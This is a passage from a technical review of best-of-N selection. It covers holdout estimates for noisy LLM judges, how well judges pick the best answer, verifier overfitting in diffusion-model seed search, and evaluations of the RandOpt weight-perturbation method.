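If the table contains more than N candidates, the method averages over every group of N, using the same rank weights that *Rent-Seeking Language Models* used with reward models. Judges often give several candidates the same score, so the method also averages over the ways of breaking ties. Sorting alone would favour whichever tied candidates came first in the table.

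The result is an estimate for a best-of-N method that scores each answer J times. In the example, it applies to choosing on two scores per answer, although the table has three. It isn't a safe lower bound for choosing on all three, because extra scores can occasionally make the choice worse. Shah and Li give the example of two candidates with true values of 0 and 0.5, where each score is too high or too low by 1, with equal probability. The chosen candidate's true value averages 0.375 when choosing on one score and 0.344 when choosing on two.

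### Why one score has to stay out of the choice

Shah and Li prove that, if the scores are independent and the judge doesn't change, an estimate calculated from the table can be exactly unbiased for every set of candidates only when J is smaller than K.

The simplest case has one score per answer, so J = K = 1. Suppose the judge passes answer A with probability p and never passes answer B, and that an answer's value is its probability of passing. If A passes, best-of-2 chooses it. If A fails, the two answers tie and a coin toss decides. The average value of the chosen answer is therefore

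p × (p + (1 − p)/2) = p/2 + p²/2.

An estimate based on one score of A has one value if A passes and another if A fails, so its average is a linear function of p. That average can't match a formula containing p² for every p. Estimating p² without bias requires two independent scores of A.

The general proof uses the same idea. If the winner is chosen using J scores per candidate, each candidate's chance of winning can include powers of p up to p^J. Multiplying by the winner's value raises the highest possible power to p^(J+1). An estimate from K scores per candidate can only produce powers up to p^K, so J + 1 can be at most K.

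The limit applies only to a fixed table. A developer who can still call the judge can use all the scores to choose an answer, then score that answer once more. With J scores per answer, this takes NJ + 1 calls per prompt, or 49 instead of 48 for best-of-16 with three scores each. One fresh score gives little information about a single prompt. But if each score has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, judge noise adds a standard error of only about 0.02 points to an average over 1,000 prompts. The developer therefore has little reason to report the selection score.

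### The price of an unbiased estimate

When no more calls are possible, an unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one. Shah and Li measure accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared difference between an estimate and the true value. For normally distributed scores, each with standard deviation σ, and J = K − 1, the best worst-case error of an unbiased estimate shrinks in proportion to σ²/√K, but the error can shrink in proportion to σ²/K if bias is allowed. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many scores with an unbiased estimate and about ten times as many with a biased one.

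The slower rate comes from close contests. If two candidates are equally good, a single high score for A in column 1 can make A the winner in every rotation that uses column 1 to choose. The errors in those rotations are then correlated, so averaging removes less of the error. The chance that a contest is close enough for one score to decide it falls only in proportion to 1/√K.

Shah and Li compared the two estimates in a simulation with σ = 1. These are some of the mean squared errors for K = 16 and J = 15:

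| Candidates in the table | N | True values | Holdout | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | All equal | 0.182 | 0.150 |
| 8 | 8 | Two tied for best | 0.118 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 8 | One clear best | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| 8 | 4 | All equal | 0.045 | 0.080 |
| 8 | 4 | Two tied for best | 0.025 | 0.022 |

The naive estimate had the lower error in seven of the nine settings with K = 16. But these are errors for a single prompt, and developers usually report an average over many prompts. Averaging reduces random error but leaves bias unchanged. With eight equal candidates, the naive estimate is too high by about 0.36 on average, which accounts for 0.127 of its mean squared error of 0.150. Averaging over 100 such prompts would leave its mean squared error at about 0.127 but reduce Holdout's to about 0.002. Holdout would be more accurate with as few as two prompts.

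The drawback is also smaller if J stays fixed as K grows, because all the additional scores then go towards evaluation. In a simulation of best-of-8 that selected responses using one score with σ = 0.6, the rotating estimate had a root mean squared error of 0.24 for K = 4 and 0.14 for K = 8. Reporting the winning scores gave errors of 0.845 and 0.831.

Another design scores each candidate once and then rescores only the winner. For K = 4, this takes 11 judge calls per prompt instead of 32. The typical error on a single prompt was higher, at 0.38, but the saved calls can be used to score more prompts. For the same total number of judge calls, the variance of the overall average was 18% lower than with the full table. This comparison doesn't account for generating answers to the extra prompts.

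### When repeated scores share an error

These results assume that repeated scores of an answer are independent. To test what happens when they aren't, Shah and Li gave each candidate a random error shared by all its scores in a table. The candidates' true values had a standard deviation of about 0.22, and σ was 0.4. Each table had eight scores per candidate, seven for choosing and one for evaluating.

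Holdout's estimate was too high by 0.039 when scores of the same candidate had a correlation of 0.1, by 0.135 at 0.4, and by 0.236 at 0.8. At 0.4, the held-out scores were too high by 0.183 because they contained some of the same error that had helped the candidate win. The correlation also led to worse choices than independent scores would have, which lowered the estimate by 0.048 and left the net bias of 0.135.

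If the correlation is 1, all K scores of a candidate are identical and Holdout gives the same result as the naive estimate. This happens with a deterministic judge at temperature 0. The rotation can't reveal that judge's errors.

An error that shifts every score in a column equally does less harm, because it doesn't change the candidates' ranking. Such errors also cancel out of the estimate if they average zero across columns. It is therefore safer to score every candidate once, then every candidate again in a separate session, than to collect all the scores for one candidate together.

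All of Shah and Li's experiments use synthetic scores, so they can't show how strongly a real judge's calls are correlated. Even with independent calls, the method estimates the judge's own average score, which can be wrong for the same reasons as a reward model's score.

### How much a judge's choices gain

A developer needs reference scores from another source to find out whether a judge chooses better answers. Landesberg's best-of-4 audit used prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had two answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The judge chose the answer with the highest reference score 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick. It captured only 21.0% of the attainable improvement over a random pick.

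The normal model predicts that the captured share will equal the within-prompt correlation, which was 0.27 here. To calculate this correlation, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores and correlated the remainders. Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Within-prompt correlation | Share captured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
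| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The prediction was within six percentage points for all five but failed badly in two other tests. GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 but captured only 2% of the improvement. In a pilot where all four answers came from one model, as they usually do in best-of-N, the judge's correlation was also 0.29, and it captured 2.2% of the improvement. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so its result is very uncertain.

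Landesberg and Narayan (2025) built the dataset using reference scores from GPT-5, not from people, as they describe in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. GPT-5.2 may have done so well partly because it shares errors with GPT-5.

GPT-5 also scored each answer only once, at temperature 1. The "perfect" pick is therefore the answer with the highest of four noisy scores, and selection also inflates its score. The attainable improvement is smaller than it appears, so the judge captured more than 21% of it. If noise accounted for half the variance in reference scores within a prompt, the judge's true share would be about 30%.

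### Ties and pairwise judging

The judge's scores in the main audit were so coarse that 67% of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt were ties. Best-of-N then has to pick at random among the tied answers.

One remedy is to score each answer several times and average the scores. With five scores per answer on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, and the accuracy of the choices rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. Landesberg also simulated a version that scores every answer once and rescores only the top two when their scores are close. It reached 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20. Neither version would help with a deterministic judge, because rescoring tied answers would produce the same tie.

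Another remedy is pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two answers together and picks the better one. Landesberg compared this with separate scoring on 7,000 pairs of answers. Pairwise judging reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and captured 61.2% of the attainable improvement, up from 21.1%. Both improvement figures are somewhat high because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. But where the separate scores tied and the reference scores didn't, pairwise judging still picked the better answer 78.5% of the time.

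The pairwise format may not have produced the whole gain. Landesberg names GPT-5 as the judge in both conditions, but Landesberg and Narayan write that the judge scores in their dataset came from GPT-4.1-nano, a much weaker model. In a pilot with 40 prompts, separate scores from GPT-5 captured 79.8% of the improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the 21% in the main audit. If the separate scores in the main audit came from GPT-4.1-nano, the comparison changed the judge as well as the format. GPT-5's pairwise verdicts would also have had an advantage, since GPT-5 supplied the reference scores.

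In Landesberg's best-of-4 tests, each judge did worse when comparing responses in pairs than when scoring them separately, even though it compared all six possible pairs for each prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini, the captured share was 12.3% for pairwise judging and 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. Pairwise judging also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, but they don't support the idea that a gain on pairs carries over to best-of-4.

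*Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found that models judging the work of AI research agents were less accurate when they had to pick a verified result from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one. Some of that drop is expected simply because there are more alternatives. If a judge is right 80% of the time on each pair and its errors are independent, it would prefer the verified result to all five flawed alternatives only 33% of the time. Developers therefore can't substitute pairwise accuracy for a test with the N they plan to use.

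### Why agreement over a whole dataset is the wrong check

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with human ratings over a whole dataset. In Landesberg's audit, the equivalent correlation was 0.47, but only about 0.06 of that came from agreement about answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

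In an extreme case, a judge could give every answer the average reference score for its prompt. With the same variances, its scores would have a correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, but they would be useless for best-of-N because all answers to a prompt would tie. The same problem can occur with human ratings, because people and a judge can agree about which prompts draw good answers but disagree about which answer to a prompt is best.

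The result also depends heavily on which answers are in the test. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to the four answers for each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured share rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing between the original four.

Overall agreement is more useful for comparing whole systems, because errors on individual prompts can average out. Landesberg and Narayan used a sample of reference scores to convert a cheap judge's scores into estimates of the reference scores. Their best version ordered 94% of system pairs correctly on average. But a conversion that always turns a higher score into a higher estimate can't change which answer scores highest. When Landesberg applied such conversions to the five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, while the captured share barely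 changed.

Using the whole dataset to convert judge scores into quality can also overstate the gain from best-of-N. The correlations and variances in Landesberg's main audit imply that a one-point difference in judge score corresponds to about twice as large a difference in reference score across the whole dataset as between answers to the same prompt. A developer who used the dataset-wide relationship to convert the winner's lead in judge score into a quality gain would therefore report about twice the real gain. To avoid this, the developer needs reference scores for several answers to each prompt, with the answers generated the same way as the final system's candidates.

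## Searching the starting noise of image generators

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each of a few dozen steps until a picture that fits the prompt remains. A number called the seed sets the starting noise. With a deterministic sampling method, the prompt and the seed together determine the picture. Trying N seeds for a prompt and keeping the picture with the highest score is therefore best-of-N sampling applied to images.

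Researchers in this field call the scorer a verifier. Like a reward model, a verifier usually gives the same picture the same score each time, so its errors are scorer bias, not selection noise. A lucky seed isn't selection noise either, because the user gets the same picture that was scored. A seed that defines a change to a model's weights, however, has to work on new questions.

### Random search and zero-order search

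Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, compared several ways of choosing the starting noise. Random search draws N independent noises, generates a picture from each and keeps the one with the highest score. Zero-order search improves a single noise gradually:

1. Draw a random noise and call it the pivot.
2. Draw N noises at a fixed distance from the pivot.
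3. Generate a picture from each and score it.
4. Make the noise with the highest score the new pivot, and return to step 2.

A third method, search over paths, adds fresh noise to partly finished pictures and continues from the most promising ones.

Compute is usually measured in network evaluations, each of which is one pass through the diffusion model. A picture made in 30 denoising steps requires 30 evaluations, so a random search over 96 pictures requires 2,880. For zero-order search, the number of evaluations is the number of rounds times the number of candidates per round (N) times the number of denoising steps. Neither count includes the verifier's computation.

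A developer could also spend all the evaluations on more denoising steps for one picture, which needs no verifier. This is a natural compute-matched baseline, but its quality levels off after a few dozen steps. Extra computing alone therefore doesn't explain the higher scores from search, though scorer bias still might.

### Selecting with the final metric

Ma and colleagues began with SiT-XL, a model that generates small pictures of a requested type of object. They used two standard measures of quality. The Inception Score is high when a classifier recognizes each picture confidently and the pictures cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and a lower FID is better.

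In their first runs, Ma and colleagues selected pictures using the same measures they used to evaluate the results, the Inception Score and FID. For the Inception Score, they kept the picture that the measure's classifier was most confident about. For FID, they kept the candidates that brought the growing collection closest to the real photographs. Both measures improved substantially as the search widened.

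They call these runs "merely proof-of-concept", because developers usually don't know exactly how someone will evaluate their pictures. The results are also selection scores, so they show that the choice of starting noise can change the metric a lot, but not that the pictures got better.

The next runs used classifiers built on CLIP and DINO, two general-purpose image networks, to select candidates. The Inception Score kept rising, but FID got worse beyond a certain number of candidates. Precision rose and recall fell, meaning that the generated pictures resembled real ones more closely but covered less of their variety. The verifier scored each picture separately, so nothing in the search rewarded variety. This loss of variety would be a problem for someone generating training data, though it may not matter to someone who wants a single picture of a husky.

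### What happens to the other measures

For text prompts, Ma and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev, a generator with 12 billion parameters, and the 200 prompts of DrawBench. They selected with an aesthetic predictor trained on human ratings of visual quality, with CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and with ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences. An ensemble ranked the pictures on all three and averaged the ranks. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that took no part in the selection, graded the results out of 100. These are the results of random search over 96 pictures per prompt:

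| Selected with | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Each measure rose most when the search used it to choose among candidates. Selecting for either the aesthetic score or CLIPScore lowered the other. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, meaning that the search overfits to a particular verifier. The aesthetic predictor, for example, tends to give high scores to highly stylized pictures even when they stray from the prompt.

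The table also allows a rough estimate of how correlated the verifiers are. Selecting with CLIPScore raised ImageReward by 0.25 points, or 41% of the 0.61 points gained by selecting with ImageReward itself. Selecting for aesthetics raised it by only 3% of the 0.61 points. Under the normal model, this share equals the correlation between the two scores among pictures for the same prompt, so it should be the same in both directions. For ImageReward and aesthetics, it is 3% both ways. For CLIPScore and aesthetics, it is −19% one way and −18% the other. For ImageReward and CLIPScore, the two shares differ more (41% and 27%), partly because CLIPScore is given to only two decimals.

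A low share doesn't by itself mean that the selecting score is inflated. Beauty and faithfulness to the prompt are different goals, and a perfect measure of one could be useless for the other. The table does show that a rise in any single score can't be read as a rise in overall quality. To measure inflation, a developer needs a second, independent measure of what the selecting score is meant to capture.

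The Gemini grade comes closest to that here. It rose with every verifier, and most with the ensemble, which used the scores in the other three columns for selection. However, the gain was uneven across criteria. At 64 search iterations, Gemini's marks rose by 7.8 points for originality, 5.4 for emotional resonance and 4.5 for accuracy to the prompt, but by only 0.6 for visual quality and not at all for internal consistency. Nearly three quarters of the total gain came from originality and emotional resonance, where a model's marks are hardest to check.

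Ma and colleagues also report that search improves a generator already fine-tuned on human preferences. Fine-tuning raised the generator's score on PickScore, another preference model, from 22.39 to 22.54, and search raised it to 23.54. But PickScore and the other two reported measures were all part of the ensemble used for selection, so this experiment has no held-out score.

### Testing verifiers on a separate task

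A benchmark with more objective tasks gives a better test. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, generated 195 pictures for each prompt and changed only the verifier. Their generator, Infinity-2B, isn't a diffusion model. It builds a picture from discrete tokens at 13 increasingly fine scales, and its randomness comes from sampling those tokens. The prompts came from T2I-CompBench++, which uses a visual question-answering model to check colours, shapes and textures, and an object detector to check positions and counts. The first row below gives the scores without search, and the other rows give the change that each verifier produced:

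| Selected with | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Number | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search (score) | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic predictor | −0.01 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| CLIPScore | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.09 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| ImageReward | +0.09 | +0.15 | +0.13 | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Ensemble | +0.06 | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
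| LLaVA-OneVision | +0.07 | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.02 |

Selecting for aesthetics improved no category and made three worse. ImageReward produced large gains on colour, shape and texture, but almost none on position. LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, raised the position score by 0.10.

These scores are held out but not fully independent of the verifiers. The question-answering model is a version of BLIP, which ImageReward is also built on, so ImageReward's lead on colour, shape and texture may partly reflect shared errors. The score for complex prompts includes CLIPScore, which slightly favours selection with CLIPScore. The object detector has less in common with the verifiers, so the result for position is more convincing.

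Riise and colleagues also plotted the highest verifier score against N, using 500 pictures for each DrawBench prompt. The score rose roughly in proportion to log N for ImageReward, CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor. They describe this as a law for how quality improves with search, but the highest score rises with N even if the verifier measures nothing useful. The aesthetic predictor produced a smooth curve even though it improved none of the categories in the table.

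### Same-metric bias

*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reported gain depends on using the same model to select and evaluate pictures. When one model did both with the small generator Wan2.1 1.3B, the gain over a single picture was 270% for ImageReward, 40% for the preference model HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore, which estimates the probability that a picture matches its prompt. When general vision-language models selected the pictures instead, the gains on these three measures were between 6% and 14%.

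ImageReward's zero point is arbitrary, so its 270% gain can't be compared with the other percentages. Its average score rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 when ImageReward selected the pictures, but only to about 0.65 when HPSv3 selected them and 0.59 when VQAScore did. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on using ImageReward to both select and score the pictures. Some of that may reflect a real preference that the other verifiers don't capture, so the inflation may be smaller than two thirds.

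In one example of the bias, selection with ImageReward for the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples" produced a picture containing a banana. ImageReward scored this picture far higher than the pictures the other verifiers had selected.

ImageReward's score rose mostly within the first batch of candidates, then stayed flat. Rawal and colleagues suggest that the model converges on a narrow kind of picture and stops distinguishing between candidates. The plateau may be specific to their set-up, since Riise and colleagues found that ImageReward's top score was still rising at 500 pictures.

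General vision-language models avoid same-metric bias but produce ties, a problem Landesberg also found in text judges. When such a model scored pictures out of ten, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for first place, and about 30% had at least 20 pictures sharing the top score. Rawal and colleagues therefore used the scores only to discard weaker candidates, then compared the rest in pairs.

### Guided search at equal cost

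Ma and colleagues proposed zero-order search partly as a remedy for verifier hacking. Because it stays close to its starting noise, it has less freedom to find pictures that exploit the verifier. On the object pictures, zero-order search and search over paths did preserve more variety than random search. But on DrawBench, with 2,880 network evaluations per prompt, random search got the higher Gemini grade with all four verifiers:

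| Selected with | Random search | Zero-order search | Search over paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 86.04 | 85.90 | 85.86 |
| CLIPScore | 86.15 | 85.48 | 85.45 |
| ImageReward | 87.09 | 86.22 | 86.33 |
| Ensemble | 88.18 | 87.25 | 86.84 |

Some of these differences are small for a sample of 200 prompts, and Ma and colleagues give no standard errors. But the local methods lowered both the selection score and the independent grade, which suggests that they searched less effectively. If they had mainly removed verifier hacking, the independent grade should have risen as the selection score fell.

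Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, found the same with a version of FLUX they had adapted to infrared pictures. Both methods used 336 evaluations, enough for 12 pictures. FID, which was not used for selection, improved from 74.58 to 66.74 with random search and to 69.15 with zero-order search. Random search also improved the verifier's score more. The test is not fully independent, because Horstmann and colleagues trained the verifier on images from the same dataset that supplied their real pictures.

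Guided search is more likely to work with the token-based generator, because it can keep the coarse scales of a promising picture and vary only the finer ones. Riise and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial pictures at each scale and extends all of them. On T2I-CompBench++, with 195 pictures each, beam search scored between 0.01 below and 0.03 above random search. It needed 1,365 evaluations, 46% fewer than the 2,535 for random search.

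That saving overstates the difference in computation. Beam search generated 15 complete pictures at each of the 13 scales, which took 15 × (13 + 12 + … + 1) = 1,365 evaluations. The finest scale still ran 195 times, as in random search. All the savings came from coarser scales, which take less computation because they contain fewer tokens.

The extra pictures that this saving allows also raised the selection score more than the other measures. On DrawBench, beam search with 390 pictures took about as many evaluations as random search with 195. With ImageReward as the selection score, beam search raised ImageReward from 1.48 to 1.68 and the aesthetic score from 6.05 to 6.16, but left CLIPScore at 0.73.

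Riise and colleagues' main claim is that their 2-billion-parameter generator with beam search beats the much larger FLUX with random search. Every score in their DrawBench comparison comes from a run that used the same metric to select images, so all the figures are selection scores. For T2I-CompBench, they compare their results with Ma and colleagues' ensemble results, although Ma and colleagues scored higher in every category when they selected with ImageReward. Against those higher scores, the smaller generator still leads in four categories, but it ties on colour at 0.83 and trails on number by 0.67 to 0.68.

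Counting network evaluations can also leave out the time spent running the verifier. Rawal and colleagues found that breadth-first search, which repeatedly scores unfinished pictures and drops the weaker ones, was slightly better than best-of-N at 4,000 evaluations. When they gave both methods the same running time, best-of-N did better, because breadth-first search had spent much of its time on scoring. At equal running time, best-of-N beat breadth-first, depth-first and zero-order search in all nine combinations of three generators and three benchmarks. The comparison on FLUX may be somewhat unfair to the guided methods because, unlike best-of-N, they needed a sampling method with added randomness, which can lower picture quality.

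### Choosing from cheap previews

If generating a candidate takes a lot of computation, a developer can score a faster preview of each one and generate only the highest-scoring one in full. *CachedSearch* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) does this for video. It generates all N previews by reusing calculations from earlier denoising steps when little has changed, which cuts the time per video from 68.3 to 34.7 seconds. It then selects the preview with the highest ImageReward score, averaged over eight frames, and generates the video again from the same seed without reusing calculations.

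Under the normal model, a search achieves a share of the available gain equal to the correlation between the scores it uses and the true values. Here the full scores take the place of the true values, so if the preview scores have a correlation of r with the full scores, choosing on previews keeps a share r of the gain for any N. The chosen candidate's full score then averages rκ standard deviations above the mean, compared with κ when choosing on the full scores.

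Saini and colleagues tested this on 50 prompts with eight seeds each. The median rank correlation of 0.905 implies that r is about 0.91. The measured share of the best-of-8 gain was 94.7%, with 63% of the compute. With 16 seeds per prompt, the measured share was 91.1% for N = 2, 90.9% for N = 4, 92.2% for N = 8 and 95.7% for N = 16, while the model predicted between 90.0% and 90.8% for every N. Verifier scores have a ceiling, which partly explains the gap. In a very wide search, the chosen candidate and the best one both score near that ceiling.

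A comparison of three ways to make previews shows that the rule is less accurate when the previews are poor. The figure for caching is slightly below 94.7% because the shares here are calculated for each prompt and then averaged.

| Preview | Speed-up | Median rank correlation | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching | 1.97× | 0.905 | 90.1% |
| Half the denoising steps | 1.98× | 0.512 | 72.6% |
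| About half the pixels | 2.33× | 0.060 | −0.8% |

Halving the steps kept about 20 percentage points more than the rule predicts. Saini and colleagues found that caching mostly swaps candidates with nearly equal scores, which does little harm, and the same may be true of halving the steps. Low-resolution previews were useless because lowering the resolution changes the shape of the starting noise, so the same seed produces a different video.

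Saini and colleagues also report 38% more gain than full best-of-4 "at matched budget", but their eight-candidate search took 346 seconds and best-of-4 took 273. In 273 seconds, their search could cover about six cached candidates, for which the formula predicts an advantage of about 12%.

All of these shares are calculated using ImageReward's score for the full video as the true value, so they measure only the loss from the shortcut. To measure the gain with a different verifier, Saini and colleagues rescored the videos for 467 prompts with VideoScore, a model that predicts human ratings of video. Selecting videos by ImageReward's scores for the full videos captured only 21.2% of the improvement that selecting with VideoScore would have brought. That is close to the median rank correlation of 0.24 between the two verifiers. Using cached previews reduced the share to 18.6%, so the choice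 of verifier mattered far more than the shortcut.

VideoScore is also a learned model, and human ratings affect all of these experiments only through the training of such models. Different learned models can make the same mistake. With the most aggressive caching, the videos had 8% less motion than full versions from the same seeds, as measured by optical flow, which tracks how far things move between frames. ImageReward scored the cached versions higher on average. VideoScore, which rates the amount of motion separately, gave the cached version the higher motion rating in 92% of pairs.

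## Searching random changes to a model's weights

Besides a picture's starting noise, a random seed can define a change to a language model's weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, search over such changes with a method they call RandOpt:

1. Draw N random seeds. Each seed generates a normally distributed random number for every weight in the model.
2. Multiply these numbers by a small scale, such as 0.001, and add them to the weights.
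3. Score each changed model on 200 training questions.
4. Keep the K models with the highest scores.
5. Give every new question to all K models and return the most common answer.

The main experiments use N = 5,000 and K = 50. Gan and Isola argue that the search works because a large pretrained model has a dense "thicket" of task specialists around it, so random changes to its weights often produce one.

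### What luck alone would produce

If all 5,000 changed models have a true accuracy of 70%, a score on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points. The highest of 5,000 independent draws is on average about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring model would appear about 12 points more accurate than it is.

The real figure should be smaller because the candidates are slight variations of one model and all answer the same questions. Suppose every candidate solves the same 60% of the questions, none solves another 20%, and each has a 50% chance of solving each remaining question. The average accuracy is still 70%, but the candidates' scores can differ on only 40 questions. The standard deviation of their scores falls to 1.6 points, and the best of 5,000 appears only 5.8 points better than it is.

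In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and measured how much the scores vary. They used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on Countdown, a task that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. When they changed a single component of the model, the standard deviation of scores on the 200 questions was mostly between 1.7 and 3 points. Independent errors would give about 3.3 points even if all candidates were equally good.

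With changes to all the weights, the best single model gained 11 points on the selection questions but only 2.4 on test questions, so the selection questions overstated its gain by 8.6 points. The selected models were barely better than random ones. On 200 held-out questions, the original model scored 67.7%, randomly changed models averaged 69.4%, and models from the top 50 averaged 69.7%.

### One answer against fifty

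Gan and Isola's main results don't contain this inflation, because they choose the models on training questions and report accuracy on separate test questions. They compare RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods, and with evolution strategies (ES), which repeatedly score a batch of random changes and move the weights towards the better ones. These are their accuracies for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, in percent:

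| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt, 50 votes | ES, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| MATH-500 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench (competition mathematics) | 28.7 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 35.4 | 44.7 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
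| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 | 46.3 |

Across six models and seven tasks, RandOpt beat the single-answer versions of PPO, GRPO and ES in 26 of 42 settings. Against ES with 50 votes, it won in 15 settings, tied in one and lost in 26.

Gan and Isola say they gave all methods equal training compute. RandOpt's search uses a million answers (5,000 models on 200 questions each), and so does ES with the settings they list. The other two methods match less closely. With a backward pass counted as two forward passes, as in their formulas, PPO uses the equivalent of about 540,000 answers. GRPO uses the equivalent of 6.6 million, or 820,000 if the listed batch size is the number of answers instead of questions.

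The larger mismatch is at inference, where RandOpt generates 50 answers per query and PPO and GRPO generate one. After 20,000 queries, RandOpt has generated as many answers for voting as it did during the whole search. Gan and Isola acknowledge that this puts the baselines at a disadvantage, though they note that people normally use such models without voting. In a separate test on Countdown, voting over 50 answers raised the scores of PPO, GRPO and ES to about 79%, which cut RandOpt's lead from at least 14 points to roughly 6.

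The other methods do better against RandOpt when each method gives only one answer per query. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, quote Gan and Isola's results for RandOpt's top model alone, using Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. That model scored 67.9% on GSM8K, while PPO, GRPO and ES all scored at least 71.6%. On MATH-500, it scored 48.5%, while the other three all scored at least 54.1%.

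In *Modular Norm RandOpt*, Yoshihara and Hamade (2026) adjusted the size of the random change to each part of the network. With 3,000 candidates and the same Qwen model, their top single model reached 64.4% on GSM8K, compared with 73.1% for ES. Even with 25 votes, the original RandOpt reached only 70.0%. Their version reached 74.2% with 25 votes from 100 candidates, and increasing the search to 3,000 candidates added 0.25 points.

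MIT's project page, *Iterative RandOpt*, describes the compute needed for voting as a practical limitation and recommends distillation, which trains one model on the answers of the top K models. Gan and Isola's distilled Qwen models scored 74.9% on GSM8K with 1.5 billion parameters and 84.3% with 3 billion. Using one answer per query, the 1.5-billion model beat PPO, GRPO and ES, and the 3-billion model beat all but ES, which scored 85.8%. Comparing single answers is fairer than comparing 50 answers with one, although the distillation used 500 training questions and the search only 200.

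### Voting without changing the weights

RandOpt should be compared with a vote among 50 answers from the original model, to show what the search contributes. When Gan and Isola tested this baseline on Countdown, it raised OLMo's accuracy only from 64.8% to 66.8%. Dufour and colleagues got 92.0% from the same kind of vote, using Gan and Isola's released prompts, data splits and scoring code. The sampling temperature may explain the difference, because voting helps little when the sampled answers are nearly identical. Dufour and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 throughout.

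They also tested a version of RandOpt that leaves the weights alone. Each candidate adds its own fixed set of random numbers to the model's scores for possible next tokens, which makes some tokens more likely on every question. Selection and voting work as before. Their accuracies for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct were:

| Task | Original, one answer | RandOpt | Random token preferences | Original, 50 votes |
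|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| MBPP | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| ROCStories | 64.0 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| USPTO | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

RandOpt's entire 25-point gain on Countdown can be obtained without any search. Across four models and four mathematics tasks, a vote among 50 answers from the original model beat RandOpt in 11 of 16 cases, without using labelled questions or searching over 5,000 models.

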